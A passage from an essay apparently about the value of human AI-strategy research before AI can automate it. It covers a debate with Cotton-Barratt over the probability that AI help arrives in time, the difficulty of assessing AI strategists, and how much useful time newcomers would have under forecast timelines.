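The calculation assumes, as the commenter acknowledged, that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work on a question or almost none. If AI did only three times as much work as people had done, extra human research would keep about a quarter of its value. Intermediate outcomes like this would make it somewhat more worthwhile to study later questions now.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but disputed how to use it. If AI will probably take over research on a question, human research on it matters almost entirely in the cases where AI doesn't, so he thought strategists should picture those cases specifically. Those cases would probably be worse for humanity, but he was unsure whether people could do more or less to improve them. Strategists might also be able to make them less likely by helping to build AI tools for strategic research early.

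The two also disagreed about how large p could be. The commenter found it hard to go above 90% for most questions and gave several reasons help might not come in time. The best systems might be available only inside a few companies. People might need an answer years before the decision, to have time to persuade others. Or AI might become superb at engineering while remaining much weaker at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt thought that the tools were an obvious thing to build and that plenty of people would want them, so help would probably arrive before the most radical changes. Similarly, he argued, someone before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

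I think Cotton-Barratt's comparison works best for questions about the very distant future, such as ownership of other galaxies, and less well for questions that need answers within months of AI becoming good enough to help. Many questions about power and control are of this second kind, and for them p depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but its forecast concerns AI research, where developers can measure many of the results and train for them. Strategic questions rarely have a measurable answer. 80,000 Hours also thought it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, because AI improves unevenly.

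A lack of feedback makes human strategists hard to assess, and it would do the same for AI strategists. Vaintrob and her colleagues warned that early systems might bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop". Another commenter suggested that people should do some of the postponable work themselves to learn to recognise good answers, much as an employer finds it easier to hire for a job they have done. They also wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or focus entirely on making the handover to AI go well. These options might differ little in practice, since careful human strategy work could supply examples for training the AI systems.

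The length of the early period matters most for recruitment. Counting from February 2026, Vaintrob and her colleagues' range puts the end of that period between August 2027 and early 2041, with a central guess of early 2031. Suppose a newcomer starts in December 2026 and needs a year to become useful. At the short end of the range, AI would overtake the newcomer before they finished training. They would have about three useful years on the central guess and about thirteen at the long end. Someone who already knows the field could contribute in all three cases, so a donor who takes the short end seriously should pay experienced people to move into strategy now, even if that means training fewer newcomers.
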